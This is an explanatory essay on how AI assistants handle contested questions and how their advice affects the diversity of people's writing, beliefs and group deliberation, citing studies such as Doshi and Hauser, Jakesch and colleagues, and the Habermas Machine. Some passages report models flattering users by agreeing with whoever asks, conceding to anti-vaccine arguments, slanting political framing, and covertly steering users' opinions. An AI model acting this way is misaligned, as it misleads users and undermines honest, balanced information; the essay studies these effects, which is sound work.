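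Cass Sunstein described a still thinner kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges and committees often agree on a decision without agreeing on why it is right, which lets people who disagree about fundamentals get on with their work. The high-street shopkeeper might accept a six-month trial to see whether trade holds up, and the environmentalist might accept it to see whether the air gets cleaner. If both sales and pollution have fallen after six months, they will no longer agree on what to do.

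### Does a model's version of a tradition count?

When a model accurately reports what a tradition's thinkers have concluded, their agreement supports the conclusion as much as it would if a textbook had reported it. That support comes from the thinkers' arguments, so asking the model again does not add to it. Accuracy is hardest to judge when the model applies a tradition to a question that its thinkers never discussed. The answers for different traditions are then all guesses by the same model, and they can share an error, as answers from different viewpoints can on factual questions.

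A model can also make ethical traditions appear to agree by softening their positions. In a 1797 essay, Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. If a model's Kantian and utilitarian answers both approve the lie, the model has left out Kant's own position. Some modern Kantians permit the lie, so the Kantian answer might be defensible, but the reader should know that the agreement depends on which version of Kantianism the model chose.

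The evidence on models' reasons gives some grounds for suspicion, because a model that appeals to autonomy far more often than people do may show the same concern for autonomy whether it reasons as a Confucian or a utilitarian. The studies above don't test this directly, since they compare models' ordinary judgements. Huang and colleagues asked four models to act as someone who strongly holds a given value. The models picked the matching action slightly less often than when simply told to find it, with a drop of at most 6.6 percentage points for any value. They could therefore mostly follow a named value, but choosing from four given actions is much easier than reasoning within a tradition.

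A model can't produce the kinds of agreement Rawls and Sunstein describe, because both depend on real people accepting something. When an assistant writes that a shopkeeper consents, no real shopkeeper has consented. Its four answers can suggest a compromise for the council to put to residents, who may reject it.

### One view, several views or a sample of opinion

If agreement among models settles so little, an assistant needs a policy for contested questions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to reflect the range of human views. An *Overton* model presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply. It is named after the Overton window, the range of positions the public considers acceptable. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a population would, so if 60% of people favour a closure, the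 model does so in 60% of its replies. A *steerable* model answers from whichever perspective the user requests, as with a viewpoint prompt.

Distributional answers suit a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but they serve a single user badly. The officer would receive one view picked at random, with no sign that others existed. Someone would also have to choose which population the answers should represent, since opinion about cars may differ between the town, the country and the world.

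Models are not yet reliable at estimating what a population thinks, either. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overestimated concern about climate change among the less concerned groups and underestimated it among the more concerned. They also predicted that men and women differed in the same way in every group, which was wrong for Black Americans. Estimates can also go out of date. According to Anthropocene Magazine, chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them in almost every region, perhaps because of old training data.

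Prompting can bring models closer to a population's answers. Russo and colleagues gave models randomly drawn sets of values, weighted by how often people had appealed to each value on that topic. The average gap between the models' and people's verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas from 31 to 5. The researchers took the weights from comments on the same dilemmas they used for the test, so the method might do less well on new ones. They also note that users often read only one reply, and suggest the Overton approach for that reason.

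The officer learns from an Overton reply what there is to argue about. The weakness of this kind of reply is that someone has to decide which views are "reasonable" enough to include and how much space each gets. It can also be frustrating. A person who has read five positions on whether to move a parent into a care home may want the adviser to say which one they find most convincing, as a friend would.

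The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, argues that an assistant should show more restraint than a friend because of its scale. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution therefore asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its assistants not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own and to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly.

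A model can favor one side without stating an opinion. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models treat matching topics from the political left and right differently, and identified seven kinds of technique that produce the difference. They measured part of it by comparing tone and framing. For example, a model might describe one party's scandal bluntly and the other's with sympathetic background. Users would find this harder to notice and argue with than an open opinion.

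### When balance misleads

Balance can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose 19 of 20 good studies find that partial closures leave shop takings unchanged, and one finds a fall. A reply that gives each side a paragraph would make the evidence look evenly split. A better reply would report what most of the studies found, mention the exception and explain what was unusual about it. Both developers' documents allow for this. Anthropic's constitution limits reticence to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and the Model Spec gives priority to views that reliable evidence supports.

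Forced balance also rewards people for loudly disputing settled facts. If models had to give each side a paragraph, a campaign against a vaccine could get half of every answer about that vaccine simply because the campaign existed. Some models already concede to individual users who argue against vaccines, and a rule of equal space would make them concede the same ground in answers to users who never argued.

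Public opinion is a poor substitute for evidence when deciding how much space to give a view. Most people can be wrong about a fact, and large majorities have accepted practices, such as slavery, that almost everyone now condemns. An assistant can report how many people hold a view without treating the number as an argument for it.

Some disputes, like the one over the high street, mix facts and values. In these cases, an assistant can state the facts about exhaust fumes firmly and still set out several positions on how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth. To do so, it must first decide which parts of the dispute are settled, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistake about this. If they all treat an open question as settled, comparing several assistants won't reveal the mistake to a user, because their answers will agree.

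## Do people who use the same models come to write and think alike?

If assistants suggest similar slogans to fifty councils, the slogans on their streets will be similar only if officers use the suggestions. People can instead edit a suggestion, ignore it or use it as a starting point for something else. Researchers have studied the texts people write with AI, the ideas they have and the beliefs they hold afterwards. These can change separately. For example, an officer may let an assistant polish a report without changing its ideas, or accept a suggested argument without believing it.

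### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known early experiment is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. The researchers also scored how similar each story was to the others in its group, from 0 to 100, by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of the others.

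| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most from AI. Access to five AI-generated ideas made their stories 10.7% more novel, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

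The rise in similarity was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI, though it was small on the full 100-point scale. The stories in both AI groups were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers built on what they were given. Offering writers five ideas instead of one did not clearly restore variety, perhaps because the same model wrote them all.

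### More ideas each, but closer to everyone else's

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, studied lists of ideas instead of finished texts. They gave 33 people tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Each person used ChatGPT for half the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half.

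With ChatGPT, people listed more ideas per task (8.4 compared with 7.3), and their ideas fell into more categories. But the ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas (a distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28), a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). Each person's own ideas were about as varied as with the cards, so people could not tell from their own lists that their ideas resembled other people's. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar suggestions but did not limit each person to one line of thought.

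The small sample weakens this evidence. So does the lack of an unaided group, because the cards may have widened people's ideas instead of ChatGPT narrowing them. The number of ideas that nobody else had was also similar with both tools.

About two-thirds of participants wrote down some ideas of their own before using ChatGPT, and only one pasted in everything it produced. Starting with their own ideas made no measurable difference to how similar the results were, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

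The type of model may matter too. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), in which people wrote more similar essays when they used InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, but not when they used the base GPT-3. This result fits the evidence that post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives.

### How large is the effect across studies?

Two reviews have pooled the experiments, and both found less variety when people used AI, though by quite different amounts. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did better on creative tasks by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small loss of variety, which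 the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at 0.33.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 means a random AI-assisted piece is more like the rest than a random unaided piece is about 59% of the time. With no effect the figure would be 50%, and with an effect of 0.86 it would be 73%. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide, because it is more recent and comes from a review devoted to this question. Only some of the studies in the earlier review measured diversity.

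De Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when a task limited the possible answers. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives finding ways to improve public transport as an example of such a task, and finding unusual uses for a paperclip as an example of a more open one. A council's question about its high street is more like the transport task.

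The review also compares essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and finds a small fall in variety, though other causes, such as a change in fashion, could also have produced it. In a few experiments, the ideas of people who had used AI remained more alike on a later task without it. Dolan reports that both findings rest on small groups of studies, so they are tentative.

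### Ideas from AI or help with one's own

AI's effect on the variety of people's writing seems to depend a good deal on what they ask it to do. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. Without AI, the non-native speakers added more variety to the pool of metaphors, and ideas conceived in their own languages were the most varied. Variety fell in both groups when AI supplied the ideas, leaving no detectable difference between them. Both the variety and the difference between the groups remained when AI refined people's own ideas.

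As in the story experiment, AI ideas raised individual writers' scores but made the pool less varied. The exception was non-native speakers who used their native language, who benefited both individually and as a group. The researchers also tried to reproduce the pool of writers with AI personas based on the participants' real backgrounds, but every simulated pool was less varied than every human one.

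Using a model to polish writing may preserve the writer's ideas and still make style more uniform. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites research in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity and gave fewer clues to the author's age, gender, personality or politics. This might concern someone who values local ways of writing, but not someone who only wants fifty councils to have different plans.

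AI suggestions can also pull people's writing towards another culture. In a preprint, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food. With AI suggestions, their essays became more like those of American participants and lost details such as local rituals.

Designers have proposed several ways to keep ideas varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) recommends giving the AI different personas, and *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) presents an interface that takes account of the AI consensus. Anderson and colleagues suggest warning users when other people have received a similar suggestion, so they can avoid repetition they couldn't otherwise see. They also suggest cryptic prompts like those on the cards, because users have to interpret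 them before they can use them.

### Can a writing assistant change what people believe?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

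The assistants shifted the opinions expressed in the posts by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had no assistant. Beliefs, as measured by the survey, shifted less than half as much as the posts did, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

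Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and about one in four accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. Haste explains some of the effect on the posts, but the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes writing. Few noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their view, only 30% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

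Later experiments on other issues also found that people's attitudes moved towards the AI assistant's position. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 *Science Advances* paper that reports two such experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that warnings about bias hardly reduced it. The half-point figure comes from a news aggregator's summary, so it deserves some caution.

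Reading AI-generated text may be enough to make people think more alike. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who read an AI summary of a debated topic moved towards the summary's stance, compared with people who saw no summary. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

It is unclear how long these changes last. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session, and the 2026 experiments also relied on a survey after the task. A slight shift in opinion after five minutes of writing could easily reverse within a week.

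### Do opinions shift or become more alike?

These experiments measured shifts in average opinion, and an average can move without people becoming more alike. Suppose a group's opinions average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an assistant argues for 5. If everyone moves up by 0.2, the average becomes 3.2 and the differences between people stay the same (ignoring anyone already near the top of the scale). If everyone instead moves a tenth of the way towards 5, the average also becomes 3.2, but opinions homogenise, because the differences between people shrink by a tenth.

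By a rough calculation from the figures published by Jakesch and colleagues, an assistant favourable to social media shifted people's opinion of it but hardly changed the spread of opinion. An answer that social media is good is scored as 1, undecided as 0 and not good as −1. Without an assistant, 35% said good and 33% said not good, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82. With the favourable assistant, 45% said good, and the effect size of 0.22 implies that about 25% said not good, which gives a standard deviation of 0.81.

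If half of a population used the favourable assistant and half the critical one, the two groups' opinions would move apart. Real assistants give similar advice on many questions, so they are more likely to push people in the same direction. But Nogueira and colleagues found that assistants also tend to agree with whoever is asking. An assistant that tells both supporters and opponents of a wealth tax that they are right could preserve or deepen their disagreement.

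To settle this, researchers would need to measure the same people's opinions before and some time after they use ordinary assistants, and compare the change in spread with a control group's. The participants in these experiments worked alone, and group discussion may change the effect.

### From similar writing to similar thinking

In an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues argue that AI is making human thought more uniform. They claim that models favour common patterns in their training data and underrepresent minority views and styles, and that people then adopt the models' wording, perspectives and ways of reasoning. They argue that as the resulting text spreads, it influences other people and becomes training data for later models, making both people and models still more uniform.

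Good evidence supports the start of this argument. Models' answers are more alike than people's on many open questions, and experiments show that people who take ideas from AI produce more similar work. The evidence on beliefs is weaker, because the article relies on the study by Jakesch and colleagues, which found a shift in average opinion but did not test whether opinions became less varied.

The claim about reasoning is largely an inference. Much of the evidence concerns how models reason, such as an experiment in which step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o slower to learn exceptions to a rule. Users might pick up a model's habits, but that experiment doesn't test whether they do. Sourati and colleagues also cite evidence of weaker brain connectivity and poorer recall when people write essays with AI. Those could be signs of less effort, which doesn't necessarily make people think alike.

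The long-term feedback loop is also an inference. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet followed users long enough to know how sustained use affects their thinking. They also accept that some uniformity is useful, since a standard language helps people work together and can reduce prejudice against dialects.

### How knowledge could collapse

Some researchers have used mathematical models to work out when such a loop would reduce variety. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. People in the model learn by drawing samples from this distribution.

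Each person chooses between sampling from the whole distribution and using a sample from AI, which requires less effort but leaves out the tails. For example, someone could interview every shopkeeper on the high street or ask an assistant what shopkeepers usually want. Everyone's recent samples form the public's picture of the subject. People are rewarded for bringing that picture closer to the truth, and they judge from past results which source is worth the effort.

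In the simulation's default version, making AI samples 20% cheaper leaves public knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth as it is with no discount. An AI that only gives samples within one standard deviation of the centre leaves out about 32% of a normal distribution. If half of all samples come from that AI, this rarer knowledge makes up about 16% of public knowledge, and if nine-tenths do, it makes up about 3%.

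The result depends on the AI leaving out rare knowledge. This is plausible, since *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that models gave less varied information than a Google search. The result also depends on people underestimating what they are missing. As the public loses rare knowledge, finding some becomes more valuable, so people who notice this have a reason to go back to other sources. The 2.3 figure comes from the model's settings and is not a forecast.

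### How beliefs could lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which people and a model become too confident because each treats the other's opinion as new evidence. Suppose 100 people each make one observation of how traffic affects shop takings, and a chatbot tells everyone the average of their estimates. So far everyone is better informed, because each person's opinion is now based on 100 observations instead of one.

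Then the chatbot learns from the same people again. If it treats their opinions as independent, it counts 100 observations from each of 100 people, or 10,000 in total, although nobody has observed anything new. Anyone who believes the chatbot will now give almost no weight to a new observation of their own. If the original average was wrong, everyone shares an error that has become very hard to correct.

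This loop depends on strong trust in both directions. If people heavily discount a chatbot's answers, or developers correct for opinions that came from earlier models, confidence doesn't keep multiplying. Qiu and colleagues also examined records of real GPT use and found that diversity fell suddenly, and stayed lower, after new versions were released. That is consistent with their hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use GPT for different tasks. People's chatbot messages are also an imperfect record of what they believe.

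Experiments have tested parts of these loops. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched. This shows that people will follow a biased system on a checkable question, but it doesn't show that their changed answers would make the next system worse.

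An experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), did pass ideas from one person to the next. More than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both, and their ideas became examples for later participants. When ChatGPT supplied many of the examples, individual ideas were no more creative, but the pool of ideas became more diverse. Here the AI's ideas were added to human ones, whereas in Peterson's model people who rely on AI stop collecting rare knowledge themselves.

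## What does AI advice do to a group's deliberation?

Most of the people in those experiments worked alone, whereas councils, juries and committees pool their members' judgements. Advice that improves each member's judgement can still make the group's judgement worse.

### Better members, worse group

Suppose three councillors each estimate how many cars an hour will divert to a neighbouring street if the high street closes. They guess 80, 110 and 125, and the council uses the average, 105. The true figure is 100. The individual guesses are off by 20, 10 and 25, but the average is off by 5 because the low guess partly offsets the two high ones.

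The *diversity prediction theorem*, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised in *The Difference* (2007), describes this effect exactly. Let xᵢ be the individual estimates, c their average and θ the true value. Each person's error, xᵢ − θ, is the sum of xᵢ − c and c − θ. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group produces a cross term, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

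(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Suppose all three councillors ask the same assistant, which suggests 110, and then revise their guesses to 108, 110 and 112.

| | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice (80, 110, 125) | 375 | 350 | 25 |
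| After advice (108, 110, 112) | 103 | 3 | 100 |

Two councillors are now much nearer the truth and the third is no further away. But the average has moved from 105 to 110, so the council's error has doubled and its squared error has quadrupled.

The theorem holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't show that variety makes groups accurate. Shared advice harms the group here because it pulls the average away from the truth. If the assistant had suggested 102 and everyone had moved nine-tenths of the way towards it, the average would have been 102.3, which is closer to the truth than 105. Advice can help when it is less accurate than the group, if it errs in the opposite direction. If everyone moves halfway, any suggestion between 85 and 105 improves the average. Shared advice is therefore most useful to a group with a common bias that the assistant lacks, such as a committee made up only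 of drivers.

The effect of AI advice also depends on how the group decides. If one councillor chooses the figure alone, there are no other members' errors to offset their own, so reducing individual error improves the decision. If the council votes and all its members follow one assistant, their votes lose the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

### Counting one source several times

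A group could limit the damage by noticing that its members' estimates share a source. People often fail to do this, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann demonstrated it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number using reports based on four computers' noisy but unbiased readings. Some saw all four readings. Others saw the first reading and three averages, each combining the first reading with one of the other three.

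Both groups had the same information, because anyone who saw the averages could work out the original readings. Suppose the readings are 120, 100, 90 and 90, which average 100. The second group would see 120, 110, 105 and 105, because each later reading is averaged with the first. Someone who simply averages those reports gets 110, because the first reading receives five times the weight of any other.

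Many participants made this kind of mistake, though others corrected for the overlap. Most had the mathematical skill to get it right, and directing their attention to the original readings greatly reduced the error. People seem to make the mistake because they don't think about where the reports come from.

A council meeting has the same structure as Enke and Zimmermann's experiment if every councillor blends a private guess with the same assistant's suggestion. The councillors would find it harder to correct for the shared suggestion, because they may not know who consulted which assistant, whereas Enke and Zimmermann told participants how the reports had been made.

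### When several AI advisers agree

People may also give too much weight to agreement among AI advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. They answered once on their own, then again after reading the AI advice.

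The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of tests. GPT-4o put the reasons for their predictions into sentences. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but the trees got different cases wrong. Participants saw advice from one, three or five trees.

Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was about 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. Three advisers also helped on the dating task but made no clear difference to predictions about reoffending. Using five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

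Agreement had a much larger effect than panel size. The table covers people who had three advisers and whose first answer differed from the panel's majority. In each cell, the first figure is for unanimous panels and the second is for panels that split 2–1.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority's answer | 84% / 44% | 56% / 28% | 63% / 35% |
| Switched when the majority was right | 90% / 46% | 54% / 31% | 59% / 37% |
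| Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% / 60% | 42% / 75% | 32% / 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong on the income task, people who started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five. Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance. But people couldn't know which unanimous panels were wrong, and unanimous panels were right more often than split ones, so it was reasonable to follow them more. Final accuracy in these cases of disagreement was slightly higher with unanimous panels (53% to 57%) than with split ones (47% to 51%).

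The researchers recommend showing users minority views, because people were less likely to follow a panel of five when one member dissented. On the reoffending task, people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38% when it split 4–1. But this caution didn't help them spot bad advice. Their accuracy fell from 67% with a unanimous panel to 37% with a split one, and they were no better at holding on to right answers. Part of the fall may be because the split cases were harder, since the researchers didn't assign which cases had a dissenter.

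People also became more confident when the advisers agreed. On the income task, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when all three advisers gave the same advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they disagreed. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed their advice.

### One AI against six people

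People sometimes go along with a group even when they think it is wrong. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, participants gave an obviously wrong answer on about 37% of trials after everyone else in the room had given it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted his method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

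The study had 165 participants in four groups. One group answered without any influence. In the second, each person joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. In one group the voice gave only its answer, and in the other it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, most people would reject the scripted answer.

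Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as six human actors do, and that an AI that gives no reasons has less influence. They base this on how far people's answers lay from a set of expected answers. The distance was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. They treat a small distance as conformity, which is inconsistent with taking the expected answers from the group that heard no advice. Staying close to those answers would normally mean that people had resisted the pressure.

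A simpler comparison, between the answers participants gave aloud and those they wrote privately, doesn't depend on that index. With the six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the reasoning AI and 0.8% with the other AI. People evidently hid their opinions from a human group but saw no need to hide them from a machine. The researchers think the reasoning AI changed people's minds, but participants who ignored it would also have given the same answer aloud and in writing.

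The experiment compared one AI with six people, so it can't show how much pressure six agreeing AIs would exert. Either way, a council that wants to know what its members think should collect written opinions before anyone speaks.

### When AI agents join the group

An AI can also be a member of a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people recruited from Chinese universities played a description game in groups of 24 that included different numbers of AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired players at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a similarity score. Players earned more money when their descriptions were more similar. They knew that a partner might be an AI.

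| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

According to Chen and colleagues, a few agents helped the group agree because they adapted to the people. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents made up three-quarters, the people adapted to them.

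The two groups that agreed most settled on quite different descriptions. Players in the group with three agents compared the shape to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those in the group with 18 agents listed its parts, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Scored from 0 to 1 on how much they drew on real-world comparisons, descriptions averaged 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. People in the group with 18 agents also reported less agreement with the final description, though there were only six of them.

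The participant numbers imply only one group for each share of agents. Members of a group influence one another, so a group of 24 is closer to one observation than to 24, and ordinary differences between groups could have produced part of the pattern. Further tests partly support the dip in the middle. Agreement was also weak in two more groups with one-third agents, even though the agents were told to imitate their partners in one group and to keep their own wording in the other. But a group with a weaker model from the same family reached 0.73, so the type of agent may matter as much as the number.

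The paper also reports that agents making up a third of a group contributed 60.7% of its final vocabulary. The formula adjusts for the number of agents, so a score of 50% would mean that an agent and a person had equal influence on average. A score of 60.7% is therefore a moderate advantage rather than dominance.

This experiment tested the effect of AI's presence, not the effect of uniform AI opinions. All the agents in a group used the same model, and their first descriptions were more alike than people's. Chen and colleagues believe this similarity drew people towards the agents. Using agents from several unrelated models would test that belief, because it could change the agents' similarity without changing the share of AI in the group. The task was also an open question, so greater agreement meant better coordination but not a more accurate answer.

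### A simulation of opinion change

The description game had no moral or political content. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) studied controversial topics, but only in a simulation where language models played both the people and the AI they consulted. The simulation included 50,000 group discussions of 50 statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. In each of seven rounds, a simulated person gave an opinion with a short reason and received opinions from another simulated person and, in most versions, from an AI.

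An AI that agreed or disagreed with its users had more influence when it had a profile of them. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

Grisold and Schneider offer these results as hypotheses to test on real people. This caution is needed because a language model playing a person may change its opinion far more easily than the person would. In an experiment described earlier, AI personas also gave less varied metaphors than the people they represented, so simulated groups may start with too little disagreement.

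### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

In the experiments above, AI gave the group its own answers, but it can also work from the members' opinions. Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, for example, uses them to draft statements that people with different views might all accept. Its developers published an experiment with it in *Science* in 2024 and discuss the results in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

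Groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting method combined the predictions to find the likely winners. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the participants voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

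Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and saw them as more impartial. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided on the issue afterwards. The findings held up in a demographically representative UK sample. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most. The machine therefore succeeded mainly because it predicted what people would accept, not just because it wrote fluently.

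### What happens to minorities?

In the experiment, the Habermas Machine included the views of small groups, which a system that looks for common ground could leave out. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the round of criticism, its revised statements gave minorities more weight than their numbers would suggest. This may be because people who already like a statement have little to criticise, so the revisions mostly address objections.

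How well a minority does depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose five residents rate two statements from 0 to 10. Four give 9 to a full closure of the high street, and a disabled resident gives it 1. All five give 6 to a partial closure with more disabled parking. A rule that picks the highest average chooses the full closure (7.4 against 6), while a rule that protects the least satisfied person chooses the partial one. The developers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate their ratings to gain influence. But with only these two statements, the full closure would also win on rankings, by four to one. The disabled resident's best chance of a better result is a third statement that the other four also like.

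The predictions can be unfair too. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

In larger groups, the outcome could also depend on who sits with whom. The developers propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, then combining the tables in ten clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. Under simple majority rule at every stage, an opinion could win with only 216 supporters, if six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters held it (6 × 6 × 6). The machine searches for statements with broad support, which should make such an extreme result less likely, but the proposal has not yet been tried at this scale.

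### Is less division a gain?

Less division often helps a group that has to act together. Someone who reads a fair summary of other people's reasons may discover a good argument or learn that opponents want much the same thing. If opinions move closer for these reasons, the group has gained something.

People might also move closer because they all read the same persuasive statement. On a factual question, the diversity prediction theorem gives no reason to welcome a fall in variance if the average error stays the same. By design, the Habermas Machine did not address the quality of information, so a group could unite around a false claim that several members believed. A contested question may have no true value to measure the group against. A council with a narrower range of opinions may decide more easily, but it may also consider fewer objections.

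In the representative UK sample, separate groups shifted in the same direction on some topics. Better arguments on one side could explain this, but so could a slant shared across the AI mediator's statements. The developers looked for a relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs and found none. Comparing these groups with others that used a different AI mediator would give stronger evidence, because a slant in one system would show up as a difference between the groups.

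Participants had no direct contact with one another, which may have helped them be candid. It also gave them little chance to build trust, which they may need when they have to carry out a decision.

People can accept a decision without agreeing with it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system to help them do so. An AI interviewed people by voice for about 45 minutes about their lives and their opinions on work policies, such as a much higher minimum wage. The system then placed the interviewees on a chart by their predicted support for a proposal and let users hear recordings of what they had said. In an experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the chart nevertheless saw the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's perspectives better.

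The chart did not consistently make people more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and it sometimes drew attention to divisions. It usefully leaves disagreement visible, but a council could use it to make an unfair decision feel fair, because people can see a decision as legitimate even when it doesn't deserve acceptance.

### Thinking with AI before the discussion

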